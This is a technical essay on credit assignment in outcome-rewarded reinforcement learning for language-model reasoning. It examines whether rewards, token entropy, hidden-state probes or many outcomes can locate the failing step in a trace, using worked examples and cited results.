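A person can still find the mistake in line 5 by reading the algebra attempt, but the final success signal alone does not show where it is.

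However, the reader finds the mistake by knowing how to expand a bracket. They could find it in line 5 without seeing the reward, but nobody could find it from the reward alone. Emadi likewise notes that the learner can read every step but has no label for whether each one is correct. A reader who supplies that label, whether a person or another language model, is adding information. In terms of Bayes' rule, reading the text sets the prior probability that each step is wrong, and the reward of 0 then scales up all of those probabilities by the same factor.

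The outcome can still help a reader indirectly, because someone who thought the attempt was sound will look again after seeing a 0. The correct answer helps more. Lightman and colleagues gave it to their labellers because it could clear up the labellers' own misunderstandings. In the algebra attempt, substituting the correct answer, x = 14, is enough to locate the mistake. Line 3 becomes 14/35 = 2/5 and line 4 becomes 70 = 70, which are both true. Line 5 becomes 70 = 77, which is the first false line.

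This check uses the answer key and the text, though, not the reward. It also works only because each line is an equation that the true x should satisfy. It would not help much with a proof, or with a solution that made no false statement but chose an unpromising method.

### Learning without locating the step

Models can still learn from outcomes. The argument above is about explaining one particular failure, while training only has to make success more common on average.

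Suppose that in world A, step 1 goes wrong only when the model omits the units. Traces that include the units always succeed, and some of the others fail. Over many attempts, outcome rewards will favour writing down the units, even though nobody has located the failing step in any trace.

A theoretical result also favours learning from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step*, study tasks where the outcome is the sum of hidden step rewards. They prove that if the data cover the possible steps well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their method fits step rewards that add up to the observed totals, and the guarantee applies to the average total a policy earns.

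This does not require the individual step rewards to be correct. In four-step traces, adding 0.1 to every reward at step 1 and subtracting 0.1 from every reward at step 4 leaves each total unchanged. A learner can therefore find a good policy while being wrong about how much each step contributed, so the theorem is compatible with the two-world example. Emadi argues that long reasoning chains do not meet the coverage condition, so the result may not extend to them.

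A model can improve from a small number of bits. In one experiment, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run provided at most 320,000 bits, and the model still improved. Training only an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters, which fits the idea that there was not much information to absorb.

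*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests why outcome rewards can work despite supplying so little information. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies far more bits, but most of them have little to do with solving the task. An outcome reward supplies one bit, which is directly about whether the model solved it. If the pretrained model already succeeds some of the time, a small change may be enough to make it reliable, and the essay reports strong gains in as few as ten training steps. By the same reasoning, outcome rewards would be hopeless for teaching a model language from scratch, because the model would almost never succeed and would need far more information than the rewards could supply.

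## Do entropy, confidence or hidden states resolve the ambiguity?

Besides the outcome reward, a trainer can easily store the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens. Unlike the reward, these probabilities change along the trace, so they might show which steps caused a failure.

Researchers often summarize the probabilities by their *entropy*, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

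H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and the logarithm is natural. The entropy is zero if one token has a probability of 1. It is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of one half each, and 1.39 if four tokens have one quarter each. *Confidence* is roughly the opposite of entropy, and researchers usually calculate it from the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote.

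### Credit weighted by entropy

Methods that use these signals typically start with the advantage of the whole trace and multiply it by a weight for each token:

credit of a token = advantage of the trace × weight of the token.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) rescales each token's entropy to a number h, which is 0 for the most confident tenth of tokens in a batch and 1 for the most uncertain tenth. By default, a token's weight is proportional to 4^h in a successful trace and to 4^(−h) in a failed one. The weights in each trace average 1, so the method redistributes credit within the trace without changing the total. In a failed trace, the most confident tokens get up to four times the penalty of the most uncertain ones. The reasoning is that a confident mistake will probably recur, whereas at an uncertain point the model may well sample a different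 token next time.

In a failed trace, Yeo and colleagues' method gives the largest penalty to tokens the model was confident about, while other methods do the reverse. One method they compare with theirs, 80/20, updates only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, so it skips the confident ones. Both choices sound reasonable, but they can't both concentrate the blame on the fatal step.

Training results don't settle whether the error in a failed trace lies in the uncertain tokens or the confident ones. On an 8-billion-parameter base model, GRPO averaged 26.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, 80/20 averaged 29.7%, and the method of Yeo and colleagues averaged 34.0%. The last two methods put the blame in opposite places, yet both beat GRPO's uniform credit. On a 4-billion-parameter model, 80/20 did no better than GRPO. Yeo and colleagues also used this model to vary the treatment of failed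 traces while keeping everything else fixed. Accuracy was 25.4% when they penalized uncertain tokens most and 31.0% when they penalized confident tokens most. The choice of tokens therefore matters for training, but penalizing confident tokens could help just by making the model try something new, even if the error lies elsewhere.

A gain from weighting tokens unequally may have little to do with locating failures. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weighted tokens by *attention entropy*, which measures how widely a token draws on the earlier text and has only a weak, negative correlation with ordinary entropy (−0.19). This raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 37.4% without locating a failing step. In a separate experiment, training on a random fifth of the tokens preserved 97.8% of the score from training on all of them.

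### Two traces with the same entropy

Suppose traces P and Q both fail. Each has eight steps of equal length, and h is 1 throughout steps 3 and 7 and 0 elsewhere. Half the traces in each group succeeded, so GRPO would give every token of P and Q an advantage of −1.

In trace P, the model is uncertain at step 3 between two methods and picks one that cannot work, which causes the trace to fail. At step 7, it is uncertain between two ways of wording the same sentence. In trace Q, the harmless choice of wording comes at step 3, and the failure comes from step 7, where the model is uncertain about a sign and gets it wrong.

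The credit for each step is as follows, where the second row simply reverses the formula of Yeo and colleagues for failed traces:

| Rule | Steps 3 and 7, in both traces | Each other step, in both traces |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize confident tokens more | −0.31 | −1.23 |
| Penalize uncertain tokens more | −2.29 | −0.57 |

Both rules calculate credit from the reward and the entropies, which are identical in P and Q, so neither rule can assign more blame to step 3 in P and more to step 7 in Q. A more sophisticated formula or a neural network with the same inputs would have the same problem. Only further evidence, such as the text, could distinguish the two traces.

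Entropy can still narrow the search. If fatal steps always came at entropy peaks, and traces like P and Q were equally common, a trainer who guessed step 3 would be right half the time, compared with one time in eight for a random guess. But the trainer would need other evidence to establish that fatal steps come at peaks.

Entropy depends on how likely the next tokens are, while the advantage depends on what happens after them. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5. If V is 0.5 after either token, the choice makes no difference to V. If V is 1 after one and 0 after the other, the choice raises or lowers V by 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases.

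### A confident slip

Fatal steps don't always come at entropy peaks. Suppose a model has half-learned a wrong rule for expanding brackets. After line 4 of the algebra attempt, it writes "6x − 7" 80% of the time and always fails. Otherwise it expands the bracket correctly and always succeeds. Writing "6x − 7" at line 5 lowers V from 0.2 to 0, so line 5 is the point of no return. If these are the only two options, the entropy at the deciding token is 0.50. Suppose the model then opens line 6 with "So", "Then", "Thus" or "Hence", all equally likely. The entropy there is 1.39, though the choice doesn't affect the outcome. A rule that penalizes uncertain tokens would therefore penalize the opening word of line 6 more than the mistake.

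The opposite rule would penalize the mistake more heavily, but it would also penalize every correct confident token more heavily. In the examples in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), high-entropy tokens are often connecting words such as "since" and "therefore", while low-entropy tokens include word endings and parts of formulas. Most of the low-entropy tokens carry out routine steps, but some are overconfident errors.

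Token probabilities do put a firm limit on one thing, which is how far a token can lower V. If the model writes a token with probability p, then

V before = p × (V after this token) + (1 − p) × (average V after the other tokens).

The average in the last term is at most 1, so V can fall by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 can lower V by at most 0.01. In the bracket example, p is 0.8 and V falls by the maximum, 0.2.

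This limit helps locate the largest value drop by ruling out large drops at tokens that the model was almost certain to write, but it has three weaknesses. First, it depends on the probability of the token written, not on the entropy, and a model that is nearly certain of one token will occasionally write another. Second, the limit is much looser over a whole step. If a step has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the probability of the step is only 0.37, so V could fall by as much as 0.63 across a step that looks confident throughout. Third, it does not help locate the first local error. A model that writes "6x − 7" 99% of the time makes an algebra mistake at line 5, but V hardly changes there because it was already close to zero. The value-based definitions class that failure as a capability gap.

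The limit also makes it harder to explain why penalizing confident tokens works, because most of these tokens cannot have lowered V by much. The benefit probably comes more from breaking the model's habits, as Yeo and colleagues intended, than from finding the steps where the trace's chance of success fell. They state that they don't treat entropy as a measure of whether a token is correct.

### What token probabilities reveal in practice

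On average, errors come with higher uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues aligned their labelled traces at the paragraph where the reasoning first became invalid, and found a sharp spike in average entropy there. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), which studies tasks that chain many small inferences, also reports higher uncertainty where the main types of error occur.

Both analyses start from a known error and look at the entropy, whereas a trainer has to start from the entropy and find the error. Suppose each trace has 100 paragraphs, 10 entropy spikes and one error, which always comes at a spike. The average entropy at errors would be high, but a trainer who picked a spike at random would find the error only one time in ten. When entropy is unusually high at the start of a paragraph, Zhu and colleagues' method writes three short continuations and carries on from the one with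 the lowest average entropy. A false alarm there wastes a few tokens, but in training it would mean penalizing the wrong step.

Entropy is better at showing whether a trace is wrong than where it went wrong. Researchers often measure the former by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 500 mathematics problems, *REWIND* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.746 for a trace's mean entropy, 0.724 for its largest jump between neighbouring tokens and 0.677 for its highest single value. The highest value does worst, whereas we might expect it to do best if one point of high uncertainty usually caused the failure. This suggests that wrong traces tend to be somewhat more uncertain throughout, though a maximum is also a noisier statistic than a mean.

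Token entropy is also a weak indicator of whether a model has settled on an answer. *ParaTempo* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) interrupted two models every 500 tokens, asked for a tentative final answer, and tested which signals predicted that the answer would stay the same at the next five interruptions. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.71 for the model's confidence in the tentative answer. Because token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, it can be low while the answer is still changing and high after the answer has settled.

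Confidence also becomes less reliable as a trace goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate, grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This makes confidence less useful for finding the point of no return, which usually comes late. The paper instead proposes sampling short completions at each step and tracking the entropy of their final answers. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, found that this measurement depends on choices such as the token budget and how the experimenter divides the trace into steps.

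#### Resampling from confident and uncertain points

Yeo and colleagues tested the connection between entropy and V more directly. For each of two base models, they took 20 moderately difficult problems and chose two correct and two incorrect traces per problem. In each trace they picked windows of 32 tokens with low and high average entropy, at similar positions, and sampled 64 continuations from the prefix just before each window. The continuations succeeded at these rates:

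| Original trace | Before a low-entropy window | Before a high-entropy window |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, 4B model | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Failed, 8B model | 3.2% | 15.9% |
| Correct, 4B model | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Correct, 8B model | 62.5% | 41.8% |

Entropy therefore carries information about V, at least on average. A failed trace is more likely to be recoverable at points where the model is uncertain. The relationship reverses in correct traces, so outcome and entropy together are more informative about V than entropy alone.

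But the experiment measured V only before each window. Detecting a fall in V across the window would require a second measurement after it, so these results don't show whether the confident windows caused the failures or merely came after them. In the 8B model's failures, V was already at 0.03 before the typical confident window, so it could not fall much further.

The relationship can also change during training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, tracked the 5–10% of tokens where the model was relatively uncertain and training had changed its predictions. Average entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6, then fell faster and ended lower in incorrect traces than in correct ones. The model therefore became more confident when it was wrong, which they call "hallucinated certainty". *REWIND* found higher entropy in incorrect traces, but it averaged over all tokens,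 so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, high entropy may not mean the same thing at the end of training as it did at the start, so a rule chosen early may become unreliable.

Chen and colleagues respond by rewarding wrong traces for high entropy at these tokens and adding a penalty when entropy falls below a threshold. They average the result into the reward for the whole trace. Failed traces then get different rewards, which is useful when a whole group has failed, but every token within a trace still gets the same advantage.

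#### Choosing a remedy without finding the position

Token probabilities may be more useful for deciding what kind of help a model needs. Islah and colleagues compared a model's probabilities in failed traces with those an earlier version of the model gave to the same text. They calculated how widely the two versions disagreed, how concentrated the disagreement was and how much room there was to change the model's choice at the worst point. They then applied a fixed rule to these three numbers to choose a remedy, such as raising the randomness at one position or blending in the earlier model's predictions.

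Over all 1,423 problems, the rule rescued 37.3% of attempts, compared with 37.2% for simply retrying. It raised the rate from 16.3% to 28.5% on the 528 problems where retrying usually failed and another remedy worked better, but lowered it by 7.2 percentage points on the others. Nobody could identify those 528 problems in advance, because they are defined by how the remedies turned out. Still, the gain suggests that the probabilities of a failed trace contain some information about how to fix it.

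They contained less information about where to fix it. Islah and colleagues also compared blending at the position where their detector found the most suspicious disagreement with blending at a random position. On problems from the same hard subset, the random position was better by 6.9 percentage points for Qwen3 models, the detected position was better by 11.4 points for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the two tied for Phi-4. A detector that reliably found the failing step should have beaten random positions more consistently, although a correction at another position can also rescue a trace.

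### Hidden states can reveal that a trace will fail

The next-token probabilities are only the last step of the model's calculations. At each token, every layer of the model produces a *hidden state*, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Researchers can train a small model, called a *probe*, to make predictions from these numbers.

Probes can predict failure well. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on 100 mathematics problems. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 other problems. Using the probability of the whole trace as the predictor gave 0.68, and using the model's stated confidence gave 0.67. Probes for other models usually scored lower, between 0.72 and 0.85 on held-out problems.

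This is strong evidence that hidden states contain information about failure that token probabilities miss, but not that they contain the position of an error. In a smaller test with 89 traces, a probe that read only the first step reached 0.79, compared with 0.80 for one that read the last token. Yuan and colleagues note that the signal appears before any error does, so the probe can't be detecting a mistake and is presumably estimating something like V. The difficulty of the problem must explain part of the signal, but not all of it. On 18 problems that the model solved only some of the time, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for correct ones.

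Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to fix the reasoning. Shifting the hidden states away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and large shifts sometimes lowered it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, choosing the best of 12 traces by probe score gave 62% accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 75%.

### Can a probe find the point of no return?

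Subhnil and colleagues tested location directly, using the labelled traces from the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and took hidden states from two layers at one token per step.

The first probe by Subhnil and colleagues learned to predict whether the final answer was correct, and reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The hidden states therefore improved the prediction, but by less than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

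An AUROC of 0.81 also conceals how many failures the probe missed. They counted a failed trace as missed if the probe put its chance of being correct at 50% or more after the last step:

| Kind of failed trace | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Has a point of no return | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The two results are compatible because only 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong. A well-calibrated probe's scores are therefore high on average, and it can score wrong traces lower than correct ones while still scoring most of the wrong ones above 50%.

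The probe was more confident about traces that had become unrecoverable than about near misses, even though near misses could still have succeeded. Perhaps unrecoverable traces have often converged on one wrong answer, while near misses have not yet converged. After adjusting for length, difficulty and other differences, the gap in miss rates between the two groups was 12.5 percentage points at 8B and 3.7 at 4B.

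A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, reversed this order. At 8B, the first probe scored a trace with a point of no return above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The same hidden states can therefore support either ranking, depending on how researchers train the probe, although the two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only cause. A low score from a correctness probe does not reliably show whether a failed trace was recoverable.

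To locate the point of no return, Subhnil and colleagues trained a *pointer probe* at 4B, which read a completed trace and gave each step a probability of being that point. They trained it on 8,971 labelled traces, tested it on another 2,289, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the label. They compared it with a *length rule*, which always predicts a step at the same fraction of the way through the trace, regardless of content. At 8B they tested only a *value probe*, which estimates V at each prefix and applies the definition of the point of no return to those estimates.

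| Probe | Share within two steps | Length rule on the same traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| Value probe, 8B | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| Value probe with entropy and other next-token statistics, 8B | 0.405 | 0.503 |

The pointer probe did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. Both scores look good only because points of no return cluster late in the trace. The value probe did worse, and giving it entropy and four related statistics didn't help. Its estimates of V at 8B were off by 0.126 on average, while guessing zero every time would have been off by 0.109.

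The probe results gave some signs of information about the position. Averaging five pointer probes beat the length rule by 0.026 in one of two training set-ups, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.050. In the other, the improvement was 0.017, and the interval included zero. At 8B, the correctness probe's score was also about half a percentage point lower at the point of no return than at other steps in similar positions. That difference is detectable over thousands of traces but too small to be useful for picking a step in a single trace.

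### What a prefix can and cannot determine

Subhnil and colleagues also prove a limit on probes that read a trace while the model is still writing it. A probe can always identify the exact point of no return from a prefix only if every failed trace that starts with that prefix reaches its point of no return at the same step.

Suppose V is 0.3 after step 3 and 0.08 after step 4. Step 5 raises V to 0.4 one time in five and otherwise drops it to zero. If V drops to zero, step 4 was the point of no return. If V rises to 0.4 and the trace fails anyway, the point of no return comes later or not at all. The prefix through step 4 is the same in both cases, so the hidden states the model computes from it are also the same, and a probe on them must give the same output.

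The prefix does not determine which step failed, but the probe could still use it to make a good guess. Out of 100 traces with this prefix, 80 fall to a zero chance of success and fail, and 20 recover to a 0.4 chance, of which 12 fail. Step 4 is therefore the right answer for 80 of the 92 failures, or 87%.

This limit does not explain why the pointer probe did badly, because that probe read completed traces. Subhnil and colleagues say the proposition does not explain their localization results, and they did not measure how often later steps leave the answer open.

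The completed traces P and Q have identical entropies, so no method could separate them using only entropy and the reward. Hidden states contain more information, because the model computes every continuation from them. A full record of a trace's hidden states, together with the model's weights, would determine V at each prefix and therefore the point of no return. Only experiments can show whether a small probe can extract that point from two layers at one token per step, and the tests so far have three weaknesses.

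The step labels are noisy because they come from so few continuations. Labels from 16 continuations agreed with a more heavily sampled reference only about 75% of the time, and labels from 8 about 64%. Even a perfect probe might score poorly against these labels, and Subhnil and colleagues think this is probably the main problem. They also mistakenly read the hidden states from positions up to 512 tokens too early. In about half the traces, the reading meant for the last step came from an earlier one, and they did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. They tested only Qwen3 models, and only on hard mathematics. A better probe could still succeed, and the averaged pointer probes give some reason to try one.

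Results are more encouraging for finding the first local error. Subhnil and colleagues cite Alvarez and Baheri (2026), who identified first errors from the geometry of hidden states, and Zhao and colleagues (2026), who detected whether individual steps were valid from graphs of the model's internal computation. The first local error may be easier to find because whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one does not depend on what the model would have written next.

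## Can many outcomes do what one outcome cannot?

Suppose a model solves problems in 64 steps, and at each step it picks one of two methods, A or B, with equal probability. The choice matters only at step 20, where A always leads to a correct answer and B never does. A trainer who doesn't know this and sees one failed trace could blame any of the 64 choices.

More traces narrow down which step decided the outcome. If the model chose A at step 5 in both a success and a failure, step 5 cannot be the deciding step. Each new trace eliminates about half of the remaining harmless steps, and after 12 traces there is about a 3% chance that any harmless step still fits the outcomes. Many outcomes can therefore locate a mistake that one outcome cannot, as long as the trainer also keeps the text of the traces.

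The example is unrealistically easy because every trace contains the same choices and one of them determines the outcome. Real traces are less repetitive, and their outcomes usually depend on several steps.

### Updates that are right on average

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, uses the same comparisons between traces but never draws up a list of suspects. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study agents that see only the total reward of each run. They give the standard formula for the direction in which to change the policy:

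average over traces of (Σ ∇ log π(step | prefix)) × R.

Here π is the probability the policy gives a step, ∇ log π is the change in the model's parameters that makes the step more likely, and R is the total reward.

To see why this works even though every step gets the same R, take 800 traces that all reach line 4 of the algebra attempt. With the earlier model that expands the bracket correctly seven times in eight, we would expect 700 traces with the correct line, all successful, and 100 with the mistake, of which 20 succeed. If the trainer subtracts a baseline of 0.9, a success is worth +0.1 and a failure −0.9:

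| Line 5 | Successes | Failures | Total credit | Credit per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6x − 14" | 700 | 0 | +70 | +0.1 |
| "6x − 7" | 20 | 80 | 2 − 72 = −70 | −0.7 |

The last column gives the exact advantages of the two lines. The trainer rewarded the mistake 20 times, but the average is still correct because good steps succeed more often than bad ones.

The price is variance. In the 64-step example, give the model one adjustable number per step, its preference for method A. With a baseline of 0.5, each trace then changes every one of these numbers by +0.25 or −0.25. At step 20 the change is always +0.25, because success goes with A and failure with B. At the other steps it is positive half the time and negative half the time, so it averages out, but only slowly:

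| Traces in the average | Change at step 20 | Typical change at one harmless step | Combined size of the 63 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The combined size is the square root of the sum of the squares. With eight traces, the random part of the update is almost three times as large as the useful part. A trace four times as long would need about four times as many samples to reach the same ratio. The random changes do no harm in this example, but a real model uses the same parameters for different steps, so noise from one step can make the model worse at another.

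Averaging also works only if some attempts succeed. Efroni and colleagues warn that when good behaviour is hard to discover by chance, the number of samples this method needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### What a predictor of the outcome learns

A trainer could also use the outcomes to train a predictor that reads a prefix of a trace, with the trace's final outcome as the label. Many of these labels look wrong, since a good opening gets a 0 whenever the trace fails later.

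A predictor trained on many traces can learn how often a given prefix leads to success. Suppose the same prefix occurs in 100 traces, of which 90 succeed. If success counts as 1, failure counts as 0 and the predictor outputs q, its average squared error is 0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1q². This is 0.25 for q = 0.5, 0.10 for q = 1 and 0.09 for q = 0.9, which is the minimum. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) derives the general version as part of a proof. The average outcome for each input gives the smallest possible average squared error, and any other prediction adds its squared distance from that average. With unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor, training therefore converges to the average outcome for each input.

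If the input is the whole prefix, this average is V. A perfect predictor would therefore find the largest value drop and the point of no return, since both depend only on V. It could miss the first local error, which may not change V.

The result is weaker if the predictor's input leaves out information about the prefix. Suppose the predictor receives a summary that is the same for two equally common prefixes, one with a V of 0.9 and the other with a V of 0.2. The best prediction is 0.55 for both, so the predictor would miss a drop from 0.9 to 0.2. The predictor also learns V for the policy that generated the traces, and training then changes that policy.

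#### Prefixes that never repeat

A bigger problem with long traces is that the same prefix almost never occurs 100 times. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to every token it writes. A particular 100-token prefix would then occur about 27 times in a million traces, and a particular 500-token prefix about once in 10²³.

Nearly every long prefix therefore has a single label, 0 or 1. A predictor that memorized the labels would fit the data perfectly. On each failed trace, it would output 0 from the point where the wording became unique to the end, so its output would not show where the trace failed.

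To do better, the predictor has to generalize from prefixes that are similar but not identical. This can work well if, for example, it treats the same equation alike when the wording differs. But two prefixes that differ only in a minus sign may have very different values, so the predictor has to respond to that difference while ignoring most differences in wording. The guarantee about unlimited data doesn't show that any particular predictor will do this. The correctness probes in the previous section were predictors of this kind, and their scores hardly changed at the point of no return.

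### What the totals leave open

Most of the theory on this subject treats the outcome as a sum of hidden step rewards, as Jia and colleagues do. The earlier four-step example, in which different step rewards gave the same totals, is an instance of a general rule. Moving any amount c from step t + 1 to step t changes no total:

(rₜ + c) + (rₜ₊₁ − c) = rₜ + rₜ₊₁.

Collecting more totals cannot rule out such a shift. A trainer can also choose a different c for each pair of neighbouring steps, so a problem with H steps has H − 1 free choices.

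Suppose a solution consists of an opening, A or B, and an ending, C or D. The totals are 0.3 for AC, 0.6 for AD, 0.6 for BC and 0.9 for BD. At least two sets of step rewards fit:

| | Opening A | Opening B | Ending C | Ending D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second version (c = −0.2) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the trace AC, the ending has the lower reward in the first version and the opening has the lower reward in the second. A trainer who blamed the step with the lowest reward could blame either one, depending on the version. In both versions, though, B's reward is 0.3 higher than A's and D's is 0.3 higher than C's, and the trainer needs only these differences to choose the best policy. The advantages are also the same in both versions, because c changes both openings' rewards equally and cancels when each is compared with the average opening.

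The agreement depends on having seen each opening with each ending. If the data contained only AC and BD, the trainer would know that BD is better by 0.6, but not whether the difference comes from the opening, the ending, or both. Long written traces are closer to this case, since each has its own opening and ending.

Jia and colleagues rely on this kind of recombination to prove that outcomes can be enough for learning. An estimate of the step rewards could contain large errors that cancel in the total. But if many traces pass through the same state, different ways of reaching it combine with different ways of continuing from it. If the errors varied between ways of reaching the state, or between ways of continuing, some of the totals would be wrong, so only constant shifts like c can remain hidden.

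Efroni and colleagues use repetition in a similar way. In their setting, an action in a given situation has the same average reward whenever it occurs, so each trace gives a noisy equation for the unknown rewards. Without noise, if one trace contains step A twice and step B once, for a total reward of 0.7, and another contains A once and B twice, for a total of 0.5, then A's reward is 0.3 and B's is 0.1. With many noisy traces, least squares can estimate the rewards. If every trace contained A and B exactly once, only the sum of their rewards could be estimated.

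### How many outcomes does learning take?

The theorem of Jia and colleagues concerns learning from a fixed collection of traces, which researchers call *offline* learning. To estimate the average total of a policy to within ε, on a scale where totals run from 0 to 1, it is enough for the number of traces to grow as

H³ × C / ε²,

times a factor for the number of reward functions under consideration. H is the number of steps. C is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the stored traces contain it. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight if C stays the same, which is expensive but far from exponential.

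Whether C stays the same depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the stored traces use each of two methods half the time at each of 20 steps, and a better policy always uses the first. If the model arrives in the same state whichever method it used, the ratio is 2 at every step and C is 2. If the state is the entire text so far, the ratio doubles at each step and C is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues note that when the steps are tokens, covering the states essentially means covering whole traces.

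A large C does not by itself make step rewards the better choice, because learning offline from step rewards also gets harder as C grows. For long texts, the theory may therefore guarantee little for either kind of reward.

Ren and Xie give more exact bounds on the number of traces needed. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, they prove that learning from totals can require on the order of H⁴/ε² traces, and that their method needs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding lower bound when step rewards are observed is H³/ε². (The exponents are not comparable with that of Jia and colleagues, who put totals on a different scale.) For a 64-step problem, having only totals could therefore require about 64 times as many traces, ignoring constants. Their hard example has two actions per step and no randomness in what follows an action, so the need for extra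 traces comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one number.

#### When every step has to be right

The trainer needs many more outcomes if an attempt succeeds only when every step does. In the earlier example of 64 choices between A and B, this would mean that each step has one right method and a single wrong choice ruins the answer. A model that chooses at random would then succeed about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, or once in 2 × 10¹⁹. Until the first success, every outcome is 0 and the trainer learns almost nothing. If each step were accurately labeled right or wrong, one trace would be enough to identify all 64 right methods.

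Ren and Xie prove that no offline method avoids this, and that the number of traces needed can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner may need at least 262,144 traces to get within 1/8 of the best success rate.

Mathematical solutions resemble this case more than the additive one, since one uncorrected mistake usually makes the answer wrong. But a pretrained model does not choose at random. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes 64 steps without error 53% of the time. Its successes and failures are then both informative. Needing exponentially many attempts is a realistic concern for problems that the model almost never solves, where GRPO groups tend to contain only failures.

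Other ways of combining rewards can hide a failure completely. In one rule that Ren and Xie discuss, a run ends at its first reward of zero or below, and the outcome is the sum of the run's rewards. A run with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 fails at step 3 but gets a total of 1, the same as a run with ten rewards of 0.1 that never fails.

#### A hard problem with only two steps

Learning from outcomes alone can be hard even when traces are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies *online* learning, where the learner collects its own traces and can choose what to try next. The paper constructs a family of two-step problems in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner needs about d²/ε² attempts if it sees the reward after each step, but a number that grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total.

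A simple example shows how adding two rewards can cause this. Suppose an action is a direction in d-dimensional space, and x measures how closely it matches an unknown best direction, from −1 to 1. The first step's reward is x, and the second step's reward is 0.5 − x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The total is 0.5 whenever x is below 0.5, because the x terms cancel. A learner that sees the first reward can tell whether it is getting closer, but one that sees only the total gets 0.5 every time until it happens to try a direction with x above 0.5. About 6% of random directions qualify in 10 dimensions, but fewer than one in ten million do in 100 dimensions.

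Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from totals takes only polynomially many attempts if some single distribution of states and actions covers reasonably well everything that the candidate policies would do. Their method has to fit the step rewards and the values together. A wrong division of the total is harmless when the data are good enough, but a learner that first fits step rewards to the totals and then explores as if they were correct can get stuck, because the wrong rewards may keep it away from the data that would correct them.

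### How far back do outcomes reach?

Emadi asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether step t was good or bad, assuming everything after it works the same way in both cases. This question is closer to localization.

The answer depends on how quickly the effects of the step fade. The *signal strength*, Δ², measures how different the states just after step t are in the two cases. The *contraction*, η, is an upper limit on the fraction of that difference that survives each later step. By the end of a chain of H steps, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² remains, and the number of outcomes needed is roughly 1 divided by this. With n outcomes, the trainer can therefore reach back at most about

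ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η) steps from the end,

which Emadi calls the *critical horizon*.

Emadi gives the example of a semiconductor production line with 10,000 test wafers and a signal strength of 0.2. The numerator is ln(2,000) = 7.60. A contraction of 0.85 gives a denominator of 0.163 and a horizon of about 47 steps, while a contraction of 0.90 gives a denominator of 0.105 and a horizon of about 72 steps. If the line has 50 stages, the horizon extends back to the first stage only with the contraction of 0.90.

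More data helps only a little. Doubling the number of wafers extends the horizon by about four steps at a contraction of 0.85 and by between six and seven at 0.90. To judge a step 100 steps from the end, the factory would need about 57 million wafers at 0.85 and about 190,000 at 0.90.

In a chain that is always either on track or off track, a contraction of 0.90 corresponds to a 2.6% chance at each step of switching from one to the other. If errors were permanent, and each later step had a 1% chance of adding a new one, the contraction would be 0.99 and the horizon about 756 steps. The horizon for a language model could therefore be dozens of steps or many hundreds. Emadi tested the decay only on simulated chains, where it matched the formula, so these experiments don't show which is closer.

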